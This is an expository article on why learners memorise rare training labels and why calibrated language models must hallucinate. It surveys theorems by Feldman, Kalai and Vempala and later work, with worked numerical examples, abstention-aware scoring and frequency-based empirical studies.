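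Deep neural networks often label 95–100% of their training examples correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. They must have memorised many labels that they could not have predicted, including those of outliers and mislabelled examples. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often has to memorise such labels to reach the lowest possible error, whereas the traditional advice is to prevent memorisation by limiting a model's complexity.

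His argument applies to long-tailed data, in which many rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the total. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i.

Feldman's basic model has N points. Each point's frequency is picked independently at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels are drawn at random separately. In the 1989 proof only the labels were hidden from the learner, but here the learner also doesn't know how common each point is. Feldman averages the error over both draws instead of looking for a single hard target.

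Let α be the random frequency of a point. After the point has appeared ℓ times among n examples, its expected frequency is

f(ℓ) = E[αˡ⁺¹(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ] / E[αˡ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ],

where the exponent l stands for ℓ. This is Bayes' rule, since αˡ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ measures how likely a point of frequency α is to appear ℓ times. (Feldman states the formula as exact. Rescaling makes the frequencies slightly dependent, so in general it is an approximation, and a good one when there are many points and none is very common.)

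The labels carry no information about the frequencies, so mislabelling a point seen ℓ times adds f(ℓ) to the expected error. The best learner fits every example and chooses the most likely label for each unseen point. Feldman's theorem follows: any learner's average error exceeds the best possible one by at least the sum, over all ℓ, of

f(ℓ) × (expected number of points seen ℓ times that the learner mislabels).

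For a Zipf distribution with N = n = 50,000, about 17% of the examples are points that appear only once in the sample. The average probability of such a point, f(1), is about 0.47/n, so together they have a probability of about 8%. If there are two equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on these points adds about 4 percentage points to the best possible error of 8.5%.

### Outliers that look like useful examples

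Some of the once-seen examples aren't worth learning, but the learner can't tell which. Suppose half of all bird photographs show one of 5,000 unusual kinds of bird, each appearing in 1 in 10,000 photographs. The other half show one of 50 million very rare kinds, each appearing in 1 in 100 million. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, about 1,840 of the unusual kinds and about 5,000 of the very rare kinds appear exactly once.

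The 1,840 unusual kinds make up about 18% of future photographs, while the 5,000 very rare kinds make up 0.005%. A learner that knew these frequencies could ignore the very rare kinds with almost no loss of accuracy. A learner that doesn't know them can't tell which of the 6,840 photographs show the unusual kinds, so it has to fit them all to get the benefit of the 1,840.

How much ignoring such examples increases the error depends on how much probability lies on points with frequencies near 1/n. If the 5,000 unusual kinds were instead 250 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 500, each would appear about 20 times. Nearly every photograph seen once would then be an outlier, and ignoring them would barely change the error.

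Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels. Not fitting a once-seen example then raises the expected error by f(1) times the margin by which its given label is more likely to be correct than any other. The learner can therefore do best by fitting once-seen labels even though some are wrong. When a kind appears many times, the learner can use the other examples to detect a wrong label, and shouldn't memorise it.

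Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so fitting one photograph helps only if the prediction carries over to others of the same kind. Feldman assumes that it does and shows this for some simple classifiers. The argument also assumes that the learner can't predict a rare kind's label from the rest of the data. If the learner can, it will fit an example of that kind without memorising it.

To make this distinction precise, Feldman defines how strongly a learner memorises an example's label:

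Pr[correct on the example after training with it] − Pr[correct on it after training without it].

If networks trained with a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.65. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example, keeps these scores low. Feldman cites experiments in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. His theory predicts such a drop, although private training also adds noise that can make common patterns harder to learn.

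### Experiments and later theory

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), using handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They used this method because retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken far too much computing time.

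The memorised examples were a mixture of outliers, mislabelled images, and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy significantly. Feldman and Zhang also found many test images that networks often got wrong when trained without one particular memorised image. The test image and the memorised image usually looked alike, which supports the theory's prediction that memorising an unusual image helps mainly with images of the same kind.

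Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe problems in which an accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its examples, including details irrelevant to the task. For example, the points might fall into clusters whose members share some features and differ randomly in the rest. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster can't tell which features are shared, so it must store them all to recognise other members. A second member would reveal many of the random features, because the two would differ in them.

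*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) measures memorisation as how many bits of information a model contains about its training data. It shows that memorisation is necessary for data with many yes-or-no features when the learner has only one relevant example. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

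Memorising can also help when the data have no long tail, as the results on deterministic labels showed. It may also help with examples that don't closely match the memorised ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can handle new combinations of rare features it has memorised.

### Calibrated language models

The same problem arises when a fact appears once or never in a language model's training data. A learner's best response to an unknown label is to guess, but a wrong guess about a fact produces a false statement, which is called a hallucination if it is plausible.

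Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over statements, computed from n training documents. They assume ideal data, in which the documents are independent and each contains at most one fact and no errors. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch on a certain day, so nobody can work them out from other facts.

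Their bound applies to calibrated models. Group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the average probability of the statements in real text. The bound also needs two conditions:

- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

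Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's hallucination rate is at least

(share of training facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − (3/δ) × (true statements/false statements) − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Suppose that half of the lunch reports in 10 million documents appear only once, and that there are a million false reports for each true one. For δ = 0.01, the last two terms add up to about 0.2%, so at least 49.7% of the lunch reports that a perfectly calibrated model generates are false.

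Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, isolate the step that makes errors unavoidable. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of statements missing from the training data. If all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/U. So if the model gives a share v of its probability to statements it hasn't seen, at most vK/U of that goes to true ones on average. By Markov's inequality, the hallucination rate is at least

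v × (1 − K/(δU))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Das and Srivastava call v the innovation rate.

Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a model must either hallucinate or be miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, but it puts all its probability on statements whose true total probability is 1 minus the missing mass. Its miscalibration is therefore at least the missing mass, which cancels the once-seen share in the bound.

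Kalai and Vempala also gave a version that drops the assumption about equal expected frequencies, but its error term grows with n, so the bound is useless for large datasets. This left open the possibility that enough data would remove hallucinations. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on n, so more data alone can't eliminate hallucinations while the model keeps producing new statements. More data can still help by reducing the missing mass, because a calibrated model then needs to produce fewer new statements.

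### Models that may decline to answer

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues included questions and "I don't know" responses in their analysis, because real models answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their setup, questions come from an arbitrary distribution. Each has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. Each time a question appears in the training data, it comes with either its correct answer or "I don't know", in proportions that can differ between questions. Saying "I don't know" never counts as an error.

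Let s be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number n of training examples. Let W be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. To define the calibration gap g, take all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/W. The gap is the difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

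error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − g.

Some efficient algorithm with g = 0 also has an error rate of at most s + 13/√n with the same probability.

A birthday question has W = 364 wrong answers. If s = 20% and n = 100 million examples, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18%, and the best possible error rate is at most 20.1%. With only a million examples, the lower bound falls to about 8%.

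As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, so we can treat those answers as drawn after training. We then use the model as a classifier that accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/W, and test it on an equal mix of correct answers and random wrong ones. On unseen questions the classifier is wrong half the time on average, whichever responses it accepts. By the Good–Turing estimate, the unseen questions that would receive an answer have a total probability of about s, so the classifier's error is at least about s/2.

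The model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's error, minus 2/W and g. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/W. If it rejects a correct answer, a calibrated model must put an equal amount of probability on the rejected responses, nearly all of which are wrong.

The theorem allows any number of "I don't know" responses in the training data. Errors remain because a calibrated model has to give answers as often as they appear in the training data, even on questions whose answers it hasn't seen. A model that memorises the answers it has seen and otherwise always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its calibration gap equals the missing mass, so the lower bound falls to about zero.

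Ordinary training on text pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap g is the rate at which the training loss changes when one scales the probabilities of the responses above the threshold up or down. If g isn't zero, a small change of scale lowers the loss, so training pushes g towards zero. Later training for helpfulness and accuracy optimises for other objectives and can increase g. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this later stage and less so afterwards.

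### Objections and replies

The lower bounds don't cover facts that a model can infer from other facts. For example, it can often infer someone's language from their country. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or other systematic matters. They also prove a version in which some unseen statements are up to r times as likely as the average one, but one error term then grows in proportion to r. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound gives no information. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to the part of the data that has no pattern.

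Another objection is that a model can look facts up. If a search finds the answer, the model no longer depends on its training data alone, and the argument about unseen answers doesn't apply. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports looking facts up, even in a database built only from the training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that searches can fail, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

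A model can also avoid errors by abstaining, as the example above shows. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

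Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of the time. They compared ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under the usual scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when each error lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

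*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that checking whether a model's answers agree misses errors the model repeats every time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues more broadly that calibration and abstention don't correct a model whose picture of the world is wrong. Both points are consistent with the lower bounds, which concern only missing information and so cover only some of the errors people call hallucinations.

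### How accuracy depends on frequency

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the theory with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below the once-seen share, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, halved the hallucination rate but made the models less calibrated.

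Researchers studying larger models have mostly measured how accuracy changes with frequency, rather than testing the bound itself. Many names appear only rarely in real training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data for OLMo-2-13B and finds that they follow a Zipf distribution, with a few countries, such as the United States and France, mentioned far more than the rest.

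*NanoKnow* (2026) counts how many training documents contain the answer to each test question. Without supporting text, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. When the researchers supplied a relevant text with the question, accuracy rose much more slowly with frequency, as one would expect if the text makes up for gaps in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy also rises with the frequency of the name used in a question. For Pythia-12B, the overall frequency of the person or thing predicted accuracy better than the frequency of the name.

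*LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model learns and forgets during training, and finds that this doesn't depend only on how often a fact appears. When a fact first appears may matter too.

Kalai and Vempala argue that most published papers appear several times in training data, so models have no statistical need to invent references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) scored the factual accuracy of 100 references generated by a language model. References to papers with more than the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, and the others scored 0.725. Many of the less cited papers probably also appear more than once in the training data, so missing information is unlikely to account for all the errors.

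*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares 16 models and finds that models recall references better when they are larger and when the topic is more common. The missing mass depends only on the data, so an effect of model size would point to another cause, such as a limit on how much of the data a model can store. The evidence isn't conclusive, because newer generations of models often differ from older ones in both size and training data, and because the study estimated how common each topic was from the number of published works on it.
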